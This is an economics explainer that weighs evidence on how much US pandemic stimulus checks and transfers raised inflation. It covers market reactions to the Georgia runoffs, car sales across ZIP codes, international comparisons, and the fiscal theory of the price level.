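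Cars show how hard it can be to separate the effects of supply and demand. American factories were assembling vehicles at a rate of about 11.7 million a year in July 2020, similar to the rate before the pandemic. By the fall of 2021, a shortage of computer chips had cut the rate to under 9 million, and car prices had soared. Falling output and rising prices usually point to a supply problem. But the share of consumer spending that went to durable goods, which also include electronics and appliances, rose from about 10% to 13%, and some of the chips that carmakers lacked went into those other products.

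Luigi Lorenzoni (2025), in *What Caused U.S. Postpandemic Inflation?*, changed this part of Bernanke and Blanchard's model by letting fiscal policy affect supply chains instead of taking shortages as given. The separate contribution of supply chains then became small, and fiscal policy accounted for a cumulative 2.4 points of inflation from early 2020 to early 2025.

At the other extreme, Brookings' *COVID-19 inflation was a supply shock* attributes the vast majority of the surge to supply, especially to companies that widened their profit margins after severe delivery delays, and finds almost no role for demand. However, it judges demand mainly by signs of an overheated job market, so it counts delivery delays caused by a rush of orders as supply.

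Different ways of measuring demand and supply sometimes give the same answer. Lansing (2025), in *Demand versus Supply*, measured demand by vacancies per unemployed person and supply by the New York Fed's index of supply-chain pressure. He also ran a second test using an existing division of inflation into demand-driven and supply-driven parts. In the 2026 revision of his paper, both methods show that demand dominated during the pandemic era. Beckworth and Horan (2025), of the Mercatus Center, a free-market research group, attribute more than 60% of the excess inflation in 2021 and more than 85% in 2022 to demand, and blame policymakers' choices for most of the surge.

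*Are Fiscal Transfers Inflationary?*, a Philadelphia Fed paper by Jonas Arias, Juan Rubio-Ramírez and Minchul Shin, treats transfers as a separate category. Transfers rise automatically in a recession because more people qualify for benefits, so they first estimated how transfers normally respond to economic growth, using data back to 1953. They treated the rest of the increase as a deliberate decision, and it made up about half of the unexpected jump in transfers in the second quarter of 2020 and again in early 2021.

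These deliberate transfers raised the price level by roughly 5% by the end of 2021, and much of that increase remained at the end of 2024. The transfers also contributed strongly to delivery delays in 2020 and early 2021, so the payments caused part of what looked like a supply problem, but supply-chain problems from other causes raised prices more over the whole period.

The 5% figure may be too high. The same model implies that transfers added more than 20% to output per person in 2021. This is hard to reconcile with the household studies, in which people spent only about a quarter of the check money within six months. The model may exaggerate the effect of very large transfers because it was estimated on much smaller changes than those of 2020 and 2021.

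Arias and his coauthors also disagree with Giannone and Primiceri about the Fed. They find that monetary policy kept the price level 2 to 4 points lower than it would otherwise have been. In their model, the Fed would have cut interest rates below zero in 2020 if it could have, so a rate near zero counts as tight money. Giannone and Primiceri focus on 2021, when inflation was climbing and the Fed kept its rate lower than it would have in the past.

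The Philadelphia Fed researchers also simulated the 2007–09 recession with transfers as large as those of the pandemic. In the simulation, prices rose less than they did after 2020 because interest rates rose much more in response. This supports Sumner's argument that the effect of transfers on inflation depends on the central bank.

### Europe and Japan as tests

The euro area sent no checks and had a deeper recession and a slower recovery than America, but Giannone and Primiceri show that its inflation followed almost the same path about six months later. Inflation there was already above 5% at the end of 2021, before Russia invaded Ukraine. This suggests that the checks were not the main cause of inflation, since countries that sent none should otherwise have had much less of it.

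Higher energy prices are a weaker explanation than they seem. Household gas and electricity prices rose much more in Europe, but motor fuel prices rose more in the United States. Giannone and Primiceri find that these differences almost cancel out in the overall energy index. Inflation excluding energy was also similar in the two regions, apart from the delay.

Europe therefore shows that a country can have high inflation without general checks. It doesn't show what happens without government support, because the euro area's fiscal response was about 7% of GDP, compared with 10% in the United States, by one estimate that Giannone and Primiceri cite. The ECB also kept interest rates unusually low. Giannone and Primiceri calculate that if it had followed its earlier policy, euro-area inflation would have peaked at 6% instead of 9%, and output would have been about 1% lower.

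In the comparison with Europe, timing is the best evidence that the American payments raised inflation. US core inflation jumped in the spring of 2021, just after the second and third rounds of payments, while European core inflation rose gradually. By late 2022 the comparison is much less informative, because the war in Ukraine, higher interest rates and the spread of price increases from goods to services affected both economies.

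The Economic Policy Institute, a think tank close to labor unions, compared 34 countries in *No association between more fiscal relief and core inflation acceleration* and found no link between the two. It used IMF figures for relief and measured the acceleration as core inflation over the year to October 2021 minus the 2019 average. American relief was worth about 25% of GDP and core inflation rose 2.4 points, while British relief was worth 16% and core inflation rose 1.4 points. The country with more relief had the larger rise in this pair, but that pattern did not hold across all 34 countries.

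This is a useful warning against building a case on a few selected countries, but the test has limits. The data end in October 2021, when Europe's surge had only begun. The sample includes Turkey, where inflation had its own causes. The measure of relief combines payments to households with support for firms, which may raise prices by different amounts. De Soyres and colleagues did find a link, using inflation data from a few months later and accounting for stimulus in other countries.

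Japan comes closest to a test of universal payments. In 2020 its government paid ¥100,000, then worth about $930, to every resident. The program cost nearly ¥13 trillion, or about 2.4% of GDP, compared with 1.4% for the first round of American checks. Yet Japanese consumer prices were flat in 2020 and fell slightly in 2021. Cheaper mobile phone plans lowered inflation by around a percentage point in 2021, but it would have been low even without them. Inflation peaked at 4.3% in January 2023, after imported energy and food had become much more expensive.

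Tighter monetary policy cannot explain this result, because the Bank of Japan kept its interest rate slightly below zero throughout. A large universal payment can therefore leave prices almost unchanged even when the central bank does not raise rates to counter it. Japan made its payment deep in the recession and did not make another universal payment the next year. The United States sent $1,400 checks in March 2021, when output was recovering and Americans already had unusually large savings. Japan's inflation had also been very low for a generation, so its firms and workers were less likely to expect price increases, which limits how far the result applies elsewhere.

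### The Peterson Institute's synthesis

The Peterson Institute for International Economics, a Washington think tank, commissioned papers on the surge from many of the economists involved in these disputes. Dynan and Wilcox (2026) summarize the project in *The COVID era inflation surge*. They conclude that inflation rose around the world but for different reasons in different economies, and that in the United States it rose because excess demand met inelastic supply. Dynan and Elmendorf reached the same conclusion about the United States for the project in 2024.

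It is consistent with Giannone and Primiceri's conclusion that demand was excessive and with Bernanke and Blanchard's that prices jumped most where producers could not keep up with demand. It also helps explain why the Japanese payment had so little effect, since producers had spare capacity in 2020.

Governments cannot easily tell how much room is left, so Dynan and Wilcox recommend relying more on automatic stabilizers, programs such as unemployment insurance that pay out more when the economy weakens and less as it recovers. A fixed monthly check would not adjust this way. They also want central banks to stay flexible when forecasts are likely to be wrong, which the Fed was not in 2021 after promising to wait.

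The accompanying volume of papers, *The worst inflation outbreak in 40 years* (2026), emphasizes that inflation fell quickly partly because people kept expecting it to return to normal. Dynan and Wilcox warn that central banks cannot count on such expectations in the future.

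## Estimates from a surprise election result and from local markets

Researchers who compare quarters or countries need a model to separate the effect of the payments on prices after 2020 from that of everything else. A few economists have instead looked for days when investors learned about deficits and little else, or compared neighborhoods that received different amounts of money in the same month.

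### The Georgia runoffs as news about deficits

*Do Deficits Cause Inflation?* (Hazell and Hobler, 2025) studies three days around the Georgia Senate runoffs of January 5, 2021. Joe Biden had won the presidency in November, and Democrats held 48 of the 100 Senate seats. Both Georgia seats were still open because no candidate had won a majority. If Democrats won both, the Senate would split evenly and Vice President Kamala Harris would break ties.

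That one-vote margin mattered much more for the budget than for other policy. The Senate can pass laws on taxes, spending and the debt limit by a simple majority through budget reconciliation. Most other laws need 60 votes, which Democrats would not have had whatever the result in Georgia. Democrats were campaigning for more checks, and the Republican Senate leader, Mitch McConnell, had blocked an attempt to pass them in late December.

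Investors might still have expected a Democratic Senate to raise inflation in other ways, such as through regulation. To test this, Hazell and Hobler listed the consequences that each of 20 investment banks and research firms expected in their reports. Stimulus came first, followed by tax increases and an infrastructure program. The firms expected the infrastructure spending to come later and to be largely funded by taxes, and Hazell and Hobler estimate that this spending added at most 0.06 percentage points to first-year inflation.

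The reports also show how much stimulus investors had already expected. The median bank forecast $900 billion if Democrats controlled the Senate, though Barclays expected over $1.4 trillion and Capital Economics had not yet put any into its forecasts. If Republicans kept either seat, the median forecast was no further stimulus. Most banks that gave odds called the race a toss-up or something close to it. So before the vote, the average expectation was:

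0.5 × $900 billion + 0.5 × $0 = $450 billion

The Democratic victory raised expected federal spending from $450 billion to $900 billion, an increase equal to 2.1% of GDP. Banks expected about 70% of the money to go to transfers such as checks and unemployment benefits, and most of the rest to state and local governments.

### From inflation swaps to an inflation multiplier

In an inflation swap, one party promises a fixed payment at a future date and the other promises a payment that depends on the consumer price index. The fixed payment shows roughly how much inflation traders expect, although it also includes some compensation for risk.

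Hazell and Hobler used data from the two weeks before the election to estimate how swap prices would have moved without it. They compared that path with actual prices from the morning of January 5 to the end of January 7, a window they chose because earlier research had found that prices in this market take two or three days to reflect news. By the end of the window, traders expected consumer prices to be 0.28% higher after one year than they otherwise would have been, 0.39% higher after two years and 0.77% higher after ten.

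Dividing the two-year response by the size of the news gives the inflation multiplier, the percentage rise in the price level caused by a rise in the deficit of 1% of GDP:

0.39% ÷ 2.1 = 0.19%

The laws of December 2020 and March 2021 were worth 4.2% and 8.8% of GDP, or 13% together. If each percentage point had the same effect as one from the Georgia news, the laws raised prices by 13 × 0.19%, or about 2.5%, over 2021 and 2022.

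Hazell and Hobler compare this with prices, which rose about 7.5% more than usual over those two years, and so attribute a third of the excess to the deficits. The 7.5% comes from the personal consumption expenditures (PCE) index, the Fed's preferred measure. The consumer price index rose 9.2% more than usual, which would lower the share to 27%. Without food and energy, the excess in the PCE index was 6%, which would raise the share to about 40%. In slides from July 2025, they put the two-year response at 0.38% and the share at about 30%.

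The total leaves out the CARES Act of March 2020, which was worth another 10.2% of GDP. At the same multiplier, the Act would add 1.9% to prices, but Hazell and Hobler caution that the multiplier may not apply to a law passed when much of the economy was shut.

### How reliable the multiplier is

The estimate rests on one event, and the Capitol riot took place within the window used to measure it. Ending the window at 2 p.m. on January 6, just before the riot, lowers the two-year response to 0.19%, the multiplier to 0.09, and the effect of the two laws to about 1.2%. The shorter window may miss part of the response, since the television networks did not call the second Georgia race until late that afternoon.

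Other market prices suggest that the riot did not cause the later rise in swap prices. Investors raised their forecast of 2022 company dividends by 3.3% over the full window, and the cost of insuring against a US government default fell slightly. The median bank that revised its growth forecast after the Democratic victory raised its forecast of output by 1.8% over two years. A riot that frightened investors should have had the opposite effects.

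As a second test, Hazell and Hobler compared swap prices with the daily betting odds of a Democratic Senate from November to January. This method implies a two-year response of about 0.74% to news the size of the election result, nearly twice the main estimate. But when they compared weekly changes instead of levels, the figure fell to 0.08% and was statistically indistinguishable from zero. The odds and expected inflation both rose that winter, so the larger estimate may partly reflect coincidental trends.

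The size of the news is also uncertain. If investors had put the chance of a double Democratic victory at 40% instead of 50%, the news would have amounted to $540 billion and the multiplier would be about 0.15.

Scaling the estimate from the Georgia news up to both laws means multiplying it by six. Prices could respond more than in proportion if the later dollars arrive when firms have no spare capacity or workers are scarce, as Benigno and Eggertsson argue they were. Prices could respond less than in proportion if people save more of a large payment, as they seem to have done with the third check. We can't tell from a single event which effect was stronger.

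Hazell and Hobler also had to get from expected inflation to actual inflation. They found that forecasts since 1983 have tended to move too little when new information arrives, so they consider 0.19 a lower bound. The pattern was strongest after 2019, but this is weak evidence about how forecasts respond to fiscal news. Forecasters in January 2021 could not have known that Russia would invade Ukraine, and an error caused by a later shock looks much like one caused by reacting too little.

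How interest rates responded matters most for applying the estimate elsewhere. One-year interest rates barely moved over the three days while expected inflation rose, so short-term borrowing became cheaper in real terms. Traders evidently expected the Fed not to offset the extra demand for at least a year. In Hazell and Hobler's model, the effect on inflation would have been about 40% smaller if the Fed had raised rates in its usual way. That would lower the multiplier to roughly 0.11 and the effect of the two laws to 1.5%.

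Their model matches the swap market only if households spend a lot of the money fairly soon. In it, they spend 51% of a windfall in the first year and 16% in the second. When Hazell and Hobler assumed instead that households spend 23% in the first three months and nothing afterward, the model predicted much less inflation than traders did. The studies of pandemic checks found similar spending in the first three months but could not follow households long enough to show whether it stopped there.

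### Fiscal news since 1947

Gabriel Fritsch and Zachary Mazlish, whose ranking of fiscal shocks underlies Sumner's argument about Reagan, study many more events. They used a large language model to imitate a professional forecaster of the federal budget and measured how news between 1947 and 2025 changed its forecasts. The resulting list of shocks resembles the lists economists had compiled by hand.

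Sumner quotes their main results. When news raises the present value of expected deficits over the current year and the next ten by one percentage point relative to GDP, the yield on ten-year Treasury bonds is 0.46 percentage points higher ten days later. The real yield, which subtracts expected inflation, is 0.34 points higher. The remaining 0.12 points is the rise in expected inflation, which would leave prices about 1.2% higher if it lasted for ten years.

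Fritsch and Mazlish's figure can't be turned into a two-year multiplier like Hazell and Hobler's, because the deficits are spread over eleven years. Real yields account for about three quarters of the rise they found, and the dollar gained 4.8%. Both are consistent with investors usually expecting the Fed to resist the extra demand, although real yields can also rise because the government has more bonds to sell. By contrast, short-term real rates fell after the Georgia result.

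Language models are trained on text written long after most of these events, so a forecast for 1981 may contain some hindsight about how the deficits turned out. The match with the earlier lists does not remove this concern, because economists also compiled those with hindsight.

### Car sales in places that received more money

*Stimulating Auto Markets* (Berger, Gee and colleagues, 2026) studies how payments to households affected the car market. It covers the three rounds of checks and the monthly child tax credit installments of 2021, nearly $900 billion in all. Used car prices rose by about half during the pandemic, far more than most other prices.

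Families with children received up to $4,300 more per child across the four programs, so neighborhoods with many such families also received more. The study ranked 22,054 ZIP codes by their average child tax credit per tax return in 2018, before the pandemic. A ZIP code with $1,000 more of the credit per return later received about $1,900 more per return in pandemic payments. The study compared vehicle registrations in ZIP codes within the same metropolitan area in the same month, so that a local lockdown or outbreak would affect both sides of the comparison.

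Sales in the two kinds of neighborhood moved together in 2019. They diverged after the payments arrived, with the widest gap in 2021, and converged again by the end of 2023. Sales in the neighborhoods that had received more never fell below sales in the others, which would have happened if people had merely bought a car a few months early. Berger and colleagues calculate that the payments led recipients to buy 5.5 million extra vehicles from 2020 to 2022, an increase of 3.2%. About 3.5 million of these were used vehicles.

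Buyers spent roughly $150 billion on these vehicles after trade-ins, including borrowed money, or 19 cents for each dollar of payments. From this figure and the usual share of cars in household budgets, Berger and colleagues infer that people consumed about 47 cents of each dollar over three years. Households seem to have spent a quarter of the check money within six months, so the much higher three-year figure supports the idea that they spent much of their savings later. The 47-cent estimate assumes that cars kept their usual share of spending, and it is too high if the pandemic made people keener on cars.

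Comparing ZIP codes cannot show what happened to car prices. Dealers ship vehicles all over the country, so a given model costs nearly the same everywhere. Berger and colleagues instead calculated the price effect from the extra demand:

price rise = extra demand ÷ (demand elasticity + supply elasticity)

The demand elasticity is the percentage by which buyers cut their purchases when the price rises 1%, and the supply elasticity is the percentage by which sellers increase theirs. The researchers set the demand elasticity at 0.9 and tried supply elasticities from 0.5 to 3. Dividing the extra demand of 3.3% by the sum of the two elasticities gives a price rise of 2.4% at the lowest supply elasticity (3.3 ÷ 1.4) and 0.8% at the highest (3.3 ÷ 3.9). New and used cars together became 25% more expensive relative to other goods, so the payments would explain between 3% and 10% of the rise, or about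 12% at the upper end of the margin of error.

By the same reasoning, national sales would have risen by less than 5.5 million vehicles. With a supply elasticity of 0.5, sales rise by 0.5 ÷ 1.4, or 36%, of the extra demand, which is about 2 million vehicles. Higher prices would have deterred the buyers of the other 3.5 million. Orchard and colleagues found the same kind of displacement after the 2008 rebates.

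Berger and colleagues also built a fuller model with separate markets for new and used cars. A household that puts its check toward a new car usually trades in its old one, which adds to the supply of used cars. When factories can easily increase output, used car prices fall slightly. When they can hardly increase it, the payments raise car prices by a little over 2%, or by about 2.5% if people expect the shortage to be permanent. The researchers then added a rise in household wealth large enough to cover the savings left over from other federal programs. Even with this addition and a permanent shortage, the model explains less than a fifth of the rise in car prices.

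Easier credit and a shift in tastes toward cars mattered more in the model. With all these forces and a tight supply of new cars, prices rose by 16–18%, about two thirds of the actual increase. Berger and colleagues suggest that wider dealer margins and a changing mix of car models explain some of the rest.

Fiscal and other causes are harder to separate than they appear, because easy credit was partly the Fed's response to the same slump and the model holds the interest rate fixed. The result for cars also doesn't apply to all consumer prices. Renters and restaurant customers have nothing to trade in, so spending a check on rent or meals doesn't add to supply the way a trade-in does.

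The effect on prices also depends on who gets the money. In one simulation, the whole sum went to the poorest third of households by wealth. Car sales rose by 20–25% and prices rose modestly when factories could expand, but when they could not, sales barely changed and used car prices rose by more than 10%. The richest third, if given the money, mostly saved it in either case. Payments to people who have lost their work to AI would resemble the payments to the poorest third, so their effect on the prices of particular goods would depend heavily on whether producers could make more of those goods.

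### What a comparison of places misses

Suppose households in one town receive $2,000 each and households in another receive $1,000. They buy from the same national carmaker, which raises its price by $500. Buyers in both towns pay the increase, so a researcher who compares the towns finds no effect on prices.

The same problem affects anything that works nationally. The Fed sets one interest rate for the whole country, people everywhere hear the same news about inflation, and later taxes to cover the debt will not depend on where the checks went. Spending also crosses state lines. If a family in Ohio buys a sofa made in North Carolina, the extra income goes to a place that may have received few payments. Local comparisons therefore work well for measuring how much recipients bought, but researchers need a model to estimate the effect on national inflation.

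A large experiment in Kenya had a similar limit. *General Equilibrium Effects of Cash Transfers* (Dennis Egger, Johannes Haushofer and colleagues, 2022) studies one-time grants of about $1,000 that the charity GiveDirectly made to more than 10,500 poor households. The researchers randomly chose which of 653 villages would take part and varied how many villages in each area received money, so they could also measure effects on neighbors. The grants were worth more than 15% of local GDP. Recipients spent more, nearby households and businesses without grants also gained, and prices rose by only about 0.1% on average. The researchers estimate that each dollar granted raised local output by about $2.50.

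Prices rose little partly because shops, mills and workers in these villages had idle time and could serve more customers at little extra cost. Villages can also buy goods from the rest of the country when local demand rises. The United States as a whole had much less room to do that in 2021, when Americans and people in other rich countries were competing for the same chips and shipping containers. The Kenyan money came from foreign donors, not from government borrowing or money creation, and the grants were too small relative to the national economy to test how the central bank would respond. The experiment is good evidence that cash need not raise prices where there is spare capacity, but weak evidence about the effects of a national transfer in an economy near full capacity.

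### The estimates compared

Most of the American studies cover much more spending than the checks. The last column of the table scales their results to the $814 billion paid out in the three rounds of checks. This assumes that a dollar of check money raised prices as much as the average dollar in the larger total. The assumption is reasonable but rough, since the Congressional Budget Office estimates that, per dollar, the checks raised output less than state aid did and more than the Paycheck Protection Program did.

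For studies of all federal support, the checks' share is 16% of the $5 trillion total. For the two studies of household income or transfers, by Jordà and colleagues and by Philadelphia Fed researchers, it is 45% of the $1.8 trillion that went to individuals and families. Applying the Georgia multiplier requires only the size of the checks relative to GDP, about 3.8%. One extra percentage point of inflation for a year counts as a 1% rise in the price level.

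| Study | Payments covered | Period | Monetary policy | Estimated effect | Scaled to the checks |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Barnichon and colleagues | One law, the American Rescue Plan | 2021–22 | Typical response to past wartime spending | Prices up 0.5% | 0.2% |
| Jordà and colleagues | Household income from all US support | Late 2021 | Rates near zero | Core inflation up 3 points | 1.4% |
| de Soyres and colleagues | All US stimulus | 2021 | Rates near zero | Inflation up 2.5 points | 0.4% |
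| Furman | All US stimulus | Pandemic surge | The Fed's actual policy | Inflation up 1–4 points | 0.2–0.7% |
| Giannone and Primiceri | All demand except loose monetary policy | To the 2022 peak | Loose policy counted separately | Inflation up about 2 points | Not possible |
| Lorenzoni | All fiscal policy | Early 2020 to early 2025 | The Fed's actual policy | Prices up 2.4% | 0.4% |
| *Are Fiscal Transfers Inflationary?* | Deliberate transfers | 2020–21 | Rates near zero | Prices up 5% | 2.3% |
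| Hazell and Hobler | Two laws, December 2020 and March 2021 | 2021–22 | Short-term rates expected not to respond | Prices up 2.5% | 0.7% |
| Berger and colleagues | Checks and child tax credit installments | 2020–22 | Interest rate fixed in the model | Car prices up 1–2.5% | About 0.1%, through cars alone |
| Fritsch and Mazlish | News about any deficits | 1947–2025 | Varied | Expected inflation up 0.12 points a year per point of deficits | Not comparable |
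| Egger and colleagues | Charity grants in rural Kenya | 2014–17 | No national response | Prices up 0.1% | Not comparable |

By these estimates, the checks alone raised American prices by between 0.2% and 2.3%. The lowest and highest estimates are the least reliable. The lowest relies on a Phillips curve that greatly underpredicted inflation in 2021, and the highest comes from a model in which transfers raised output by an implausible 20%. Most of the others are between 0.4% and 1.4%, which is about a twentieth to a fifth of the 7.5% by which prices rose more than usual in 2021 and 2022.

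Within that narrower range, the Georgia figure of 0.7% has the clearest link between cause and effect, but it is very uncertain. Ending the window before the riot would halve it, and using the betting odds would nearly double it. The Fed's policy matters as much as the method, because nearly all these estimates are for payments made while interest rates were close to zero.

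## Fiscal dominance and transfers that no future tax will cover

When the Fed raised its interest rate above 5% in 2022 and 2023, the government's interest bill rose too, and the Treasury could pay it by borrowing from the public. If a government cannot borrow more and will not raise taxes, the central bank has to set its policy to meet the government's need for money, which economists call fiscal dominance. A permanent income paid in money that the Fed never withdraws would start close to fiscal dominance, because its supporters would be ruling out in advance the taxes that normally cover government spending.

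### Tight money now and more money later

The classic argument that a central bank cannot control inflation alone comes from Sargent and Wallace (1981), in *Some Unpleasant Monetarist Arithmetic*. It starts from the government's budget. With everything measured as a share of GDP, and with interest and growth in real terms, debt changes each year as follows:

new debt level = old debt level × (1 + interest rate − growth rate) + primary deficit − new money

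The primary deficit is spending, excluding interest, minus taxes. New money is the part of the bill that the central bank covers by creating money.

Suppose debt equals 100% of GDP, the interest rate is 4%, the economy grows 2% a year and the primary deficit is 1% of GDP. Interest net of growth adds 2% of GDP to the debt each year and the primary deficit adds another 1%. To keep the debt at 100%, the central bank has to create money worth 3% of GDP every year.

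Now suppose a new central bank governor wants lower inflation and creates money worth only 1% of GDP a year for ten years. That covers the primary deficit but none of the interest, so the debt grows by 2% a year and reaches 122% of GDP. If investors will not hold more than that, from the eleventh year the central bank must create 3.4% of GDP a year to cover the 1% primary deficit and the 2% interest on the larger debt.

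| Policy | New money per year, years 1–10 | Debt after ten years | New money per year from year 11 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Steady money creation | 3% of GDP | 100% of GDP | 3% of GDP |
| Tight money first | 1% of GDP | 122% of GDP | 3.4% of GDP |

The extra 0.4% is interest on the debt that built up while money was tight. Because of it, inflation is permanently higher after ten years of being lower. Bhattacharya and Haslag make the same point in *Monetary Policy Arithmetic*, where the government ends up printing money faster than if it had printed from the start.

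Tight money can fail to lower inflation even at first. People who expect prices to rise faster later want to hold less money today, and as they spend it, prices start rising now. Sargent and Wallace gave a "spectacular" example of this. Werning (2024), in *Recalculating Sargent and Wallace's "Some Unpleasant Monetarist Arithmetic"*, reworked the example for a central bank that sets interest rates, as modern ones do, and found a variant that strengthens the conclusion.

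The result depends on two assumptions that Buiter identified in *Comment on T. J. Sargent and N. Wallace*. Investors must be willing to hold only a limited amount of debt, and the government must set its deficit first, leaving the central bank to adapt. If the central bank held out and Congress gave way, Congress would turn the 1% primary deficit into a 2% surplus, and the central bank would not need to print money.

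The arithmetic also requires an interest rate above the growth rate. With interest at 1% and growth at 2%, a debt of 100% of GDP shrinks relative to the economy by 1% of GDP a year, so the government can run a primary deficit of 1% of GDP forever without creating money. *Is It Time for Some Unpleasant Monetarist Arithmetic?* (Andolfatto, 2021) uses a model of this kind to explain how low inflation, low interest rates and large primary deficits can coexist, as they did in the 2010s.

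Even where the assumptions hold, the effect may be small. Dotsey (1996), in *Some Not-So-Unpleasant Monetarist Arithmetic*, fitted a model to the US economy and found that inflation behaved much the same whether or not monetary policy responded to the debt. But federal debt was then about half as large relative to GDP as it is now.

### Whether the central bank or the budget leads

Sargent and Wallace left open whether the monetary or the fiscal authority gives way. Leeper (1991), in *Equilibria under 'active' and 'passive' monetary and fiscal policies*, turned this into a question about how each authority responds to inflation and debt. Leeper calls an authority active if it ignores the government's debt and passive if it must adjust to it.

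The central bank is active if it raises its interest rate by more than one point for each point of inflation. The government is passive if it raises taxes by more than the interest on any new debt. At a real interest rate of 2%, for example, $100 of extra debt costs $2 a year in interest. If taxes rise by $3 a year, the extra debt gradually disappears, but if they rise by only $1, it grows without end unless inflation shrinks it.

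| | Taxes rise enough to repay new debt | Taxes do not rise enough |
|---|---|---|
| **Central bank responds strongly to inflation** | The central bank controls inflation and taxpayers cover the debt | The debt grows without limit, so one side must eventually give way |
| **Central bank responds weakly** | Nothing pins down the price level | Inflation reduces the debt to what taxes will cover |

Most economics textbooks describe the case in the upper left cell. Fiscal dominance is the case in the lower right cell, where a deficit raises inflation now or later, and tighter monetary policy raises future inflation.

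Leeper also shows that a country can be in the lower right cell even if its government usually raises little revenue by creating money. On average, the US government has raised about as much this way as from its excise tax on liquor. The cell depends on how a government deals with unexpected debt. A government could cover every surprise increase with new money and still raise very little from money creation in an average year.

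### The fiscal theory of the price level

John Cochrane of Stanford's Hoover Institution is the best-known advocate of the fiscal theory of the price level, which describes how prices are set when the budget leads. Cochrane (2022), in *Fiscal Histories*, compares government debt to a company's shares. A share is worth the dividends that investors expect, discounted to the present. The debt is worth the primary surpluses, or taxes minus non-interest spending, that people expect the government to run:

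debt in dollars ÷ price level = present value of expected primary surpluses

Currency and bank reserves count as debt here, since they are claims on the government too.

Suppose a basket of goods costs $100 in a small economy. The government owes $10,000, and people expect future budget surpluses worth 100 baskets in today's terms. At that price, the surpluses exactly cover the debt. The government then hands out another $1,000 in bonds, and everybody understands that taxes will never rise to repay it. There are now $11,000 of claims on the same 100 baskets. People try to exchange the extra claims for goods, which pushes up prices until a basket costs $110.

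| What people expect | Future surpluses | Debt | Price of a basket |
|---|---|---|---|
| Taxes will cover none of the new debt | 100 baskets | $11,000 | $110 |
| Taxes will cover half of it | 105 baskets | $11,000 | $104.76 |
| Taxes will cover all of it | 110 baskets | $11,000 | $100 |

In the first row, the old bondholders pay for the transfer. Their $10,000 used to buy 100 baskets and now buys 91, and the people who received the new bonds can buy the other nine.

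Whether the government hands out bonds or money makes no difference in this example. Cochrane (2025), in *Monetary-Fiscal Interactions*, argues that a helicopter drop announced together with a tax to take back all the money next year would probably cause no inflation, while a bond that nobody expects taxes to cover is as inflationary as cash. Buiter's model gives a similar result for permanent transfers, but he and Cochrane would disagree about money that merely replaces bonds.

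Cochrane thinks the Fed's bond purchases settle whether exchanging reserves for bonds causes inflation by itself. The Fed bought bonds on a similar scale after 2008 and in the pandemic, but inflation took off only when the government was also giving the money away. In his view, exchanging reserves for bonds is like changing a $20 bill into smaller notes. The contrast between the two periods is weak evidence for the fiscal theory in particular, because unemployment was high for years after 2008 and goods were scarce in 2021, and because the growth in households' bank deposits would explain the difference in inflation equally well.

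Actual prices rise gradually. In Cochrane's simulation of an unfunded deficit of 1% of GDP, with the central bank leaving interest rates alone, inflation climbs for about a year and then fades. During that time, bondholders earn less than inflation, and their losses pay for the deficit. If the central bank raises rates, inflation is lower at first and higher later. Cochrane's *Inflation Past, Present and Future* calls for fiscal and monetary tightening together because the Fed alone can only choose when the inflation comes.

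### Funded and unfunded spending after 2020

Federal debt rose by nearly 30% in the pandemic, according to Cochrane's *Fiscal Inflation*. If people had expected none of the new debt to be repaid, the formula implies that prices would have risen by the same percentage. From 2021 to 2023, prices actually rose about 11% more than they would have at the Fed's 2% target. Under the formula, this implies that people expected future taxes or spending cuts to cover a little over half of the new debt. This estimate is very rough because it ignores long-term bonds, changes in interest rates and the borrowing that people already expected in 2019.

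The market reaction to the Georgia runoffs points to a similar conclusion. The news raised expected spending by 2.1% of GDP. Federal debt was about as large as GDP, so if none of that spending were funded, prices should eventually have risen by about 2.1%. Traders raised their forecast of prices ten years ahead by 0.77%, as if they expected a bit more than a third of the spending to remain unfunded.

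Bianchi, Faccini and Melosi (2023), in *A Fiscal Theory of Persistent Inflation*, try to measure this split with a model that has two kinds of federal transfer. If a transfer is funded, the government later raises taxes or cuts spending to cover it, and the central bank fights any inflation in the meantime. If it is unfunded, the central bank lets inflation rise enough to stabilize that part of the debt. Many households in the model spend whatever they receive, so even a funded transfer can raise demand a little.

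Nobody can see which transfers people regard as funded, so Bianchi and his coauthors infer this from how the economy behaves. After a funded transfer, debt rises relative to GDP and inflation hardly changes. After an unfunded one, inflation rises for years, the real interest rate falls, and debt falls relative to GDP because output and prices both grow. A lasting supply problem would also raise inflation, but the central bank would respond by increasing real interest rates.

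They estimated the model on American data from 1960 to 2022. In their estimates the CARES Act of March 2020 was partly unfunded, though the unfunded share only began to rise in the second half of that year, after the Fed announced that it would let inflation run above 2% for a while. The American Rescue Plan raised it again. Bianchi and colleagues then reran history with every dollar still paid out but with taxes expected to cover the transfers:

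| Transfers that people expect taxes to cover | Inflation |
|---|---|
| Actual mix | Peaks at 8.6% |
| Everything from 2021 onward | Peaks at 5.5% |
| Everything from 2020 onward | Falls below zero |

The 3.1-point difference between the first two rows comes purely from expectations about repayment. The same checks would have raised inflation only modestly if Congress had passed them with a credible tax attached, which fits Parker and colleagues' finding that households spent little of the third check. However, the economy in the last row is unhealthy, with hours worked falling a long way because interest rates are stuck at zero and people expect to be taxed.

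As a further test, they re-estimated the model using only data available in spring 2021. Without the American Rescue Plan, it forecast that inflation would peak at 3.7%. When they added the first-quarter jump in transfers and assumed that people would treat the usual historical share of it as unfunded, the forecast peak was 6.3%, and the forecast path for 2021 closely matched actual inflation. They presented these results in the summer of 2021, when most Fed officials expected inflation to fade.

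### Thirty-seven countries compared

Barro and Bianchi (2023), in *Fiscal Influences on Inflation in OECD Countries, 2020-2023*, apply the fiscal theory to 37 mostly rich countries. They reason that if governments pay for extra spending by letting inflation devalue their debt, the inflation needed depends on how much debt there is to devalue:

extra inflation per year = share paid for by inflation × extra spending ÷ (debt × average life of the debt)

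Suppose a government spends an extra 10% of GDP in total over 2020 and 2021, close to the average for these countries. Its debt is 100% of GDP, with an average life of five years. If inflation alone covered this spending, it would have to run 10 ÷ (1 × 5), or 2 points, above normal for several years. The 1 is the ratio of debt to GDP, and the 5 is the debt's average life in years. With debt at 50% of GDP, inflation would have to run 4 points above normal, because bondholders would lose half as much from each point.

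Barro and Bianchi compared this measure with how far average inflation in 2020–23 exceeded its 2010–19 average, treating the euro area as one economy. They estimate that inflation paid for about 80% of the extra spending (76% using overall consumer prices, 82% excluding food and energy), and that ordinary taxes and later spending cuts covered the rest. The margin of error includes 100%. The same method gives about 8% for the 2010s, so in their account governments normally repay what they borrow and resort to inflation in emergencies.

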